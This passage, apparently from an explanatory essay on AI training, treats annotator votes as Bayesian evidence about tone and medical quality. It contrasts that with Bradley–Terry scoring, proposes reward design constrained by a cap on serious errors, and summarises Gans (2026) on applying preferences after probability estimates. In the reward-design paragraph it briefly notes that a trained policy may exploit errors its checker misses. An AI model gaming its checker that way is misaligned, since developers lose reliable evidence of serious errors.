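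$$\frac{P(A \text{ better} \mid v, c)}{P(B \text{ better} \mid v, c)} = \frac{P(A \text{ better})}{P(B \text{ better})} \times \frac{P(v \mid A \text{ better})}{P(v \mid B \text{ better})} \times \frac{P(c \mid A \text{ better})}{P(c \mid B \text{ better})}.$$

Suppose annotators vote 75 to 25 for a soothing answer about back pain over a blunt one, and both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote. Annotators judge tone well, so this vote might be nine times as likely if the soothing answer has the better tone than if it doesn't, which makes it 90% likely to have the better tone. They judge medicine poorly, so the ratio for medical quality might be only 1.5, which makes the soothing answer 60% likely to be medically better. If a doctor then rejects the soothing answer, and that verdict is nine times as likely when the answer is medically worse, the 60% falls to 14%. The Bradley–Terry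 model uses only the votes, so it scores the soothing answer 1.10 higher in all three cases.

To use votes in this way, developers have to ask about tone and accuracy separately and record who judged, by what standard and with what information. They also need to estimate how reliable annotators are on each question. Repeating some items shows how consistent annotators are, but checking whether they are right requires expert review or later outcomes for at least a sample of the answers. The ratios above are invented, and a developer who guessed them would only be using a formula to hide their own judgement.

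Reward design would change as well. A weighted sum allows enough charm to make up for a dangerous mistake. A developer can instead use preferences to choose among responses that already meet a standard:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{serious error}) \leq \delta,$$

with the usual penalty for drift. Someone has to set the limit $\delta$ and define a serious error, and the policy may learn to exploit any error that the checker misses.

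For some decisions, training can leave preferences out until the end. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a system that predicts whether something is the case, such as whether a pain has a serious cause. If an unnecessary visit to the doctor costs $c_{FP}$ and a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$, a person should go whenever the probability of illness is at least

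$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

Someone who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a wasted doctor's visit should go if the probability of illness is at least 10%. The threshold rises to 25% for someone who would lose a day's pay by going and so considers a missed illness only three times as bad. An assistant that accurately reports a probability of 15% lets both people make the right choice, while one trained on the first person's preferences just tells both to go.

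Gans proves that, under certain conditions, learning accurate probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as building preferences into training for every decision of this kind. One condition is that building preferences in makes extra information less valuable to the system. He notes that this can fail for common ways of weighting errors. People must also be able to apply the threshold, and when that takes too much effort, building the preferences in can be better. He similarly concludes that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and the reward tracks quality, but reduces flexibility when people want different things. These results are theoretical and include no experiments on language models.

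On some questions, people's preferences determine the right answer rather than provide evidence of a separate fact. If users want shorter greetings, their preference is almost all that matters. Similarly, if a community has the authority to decide how an assistant should treat its sacred texts, its vote settles the question for the developer, who shouldn't discount it as a noisy measurement.
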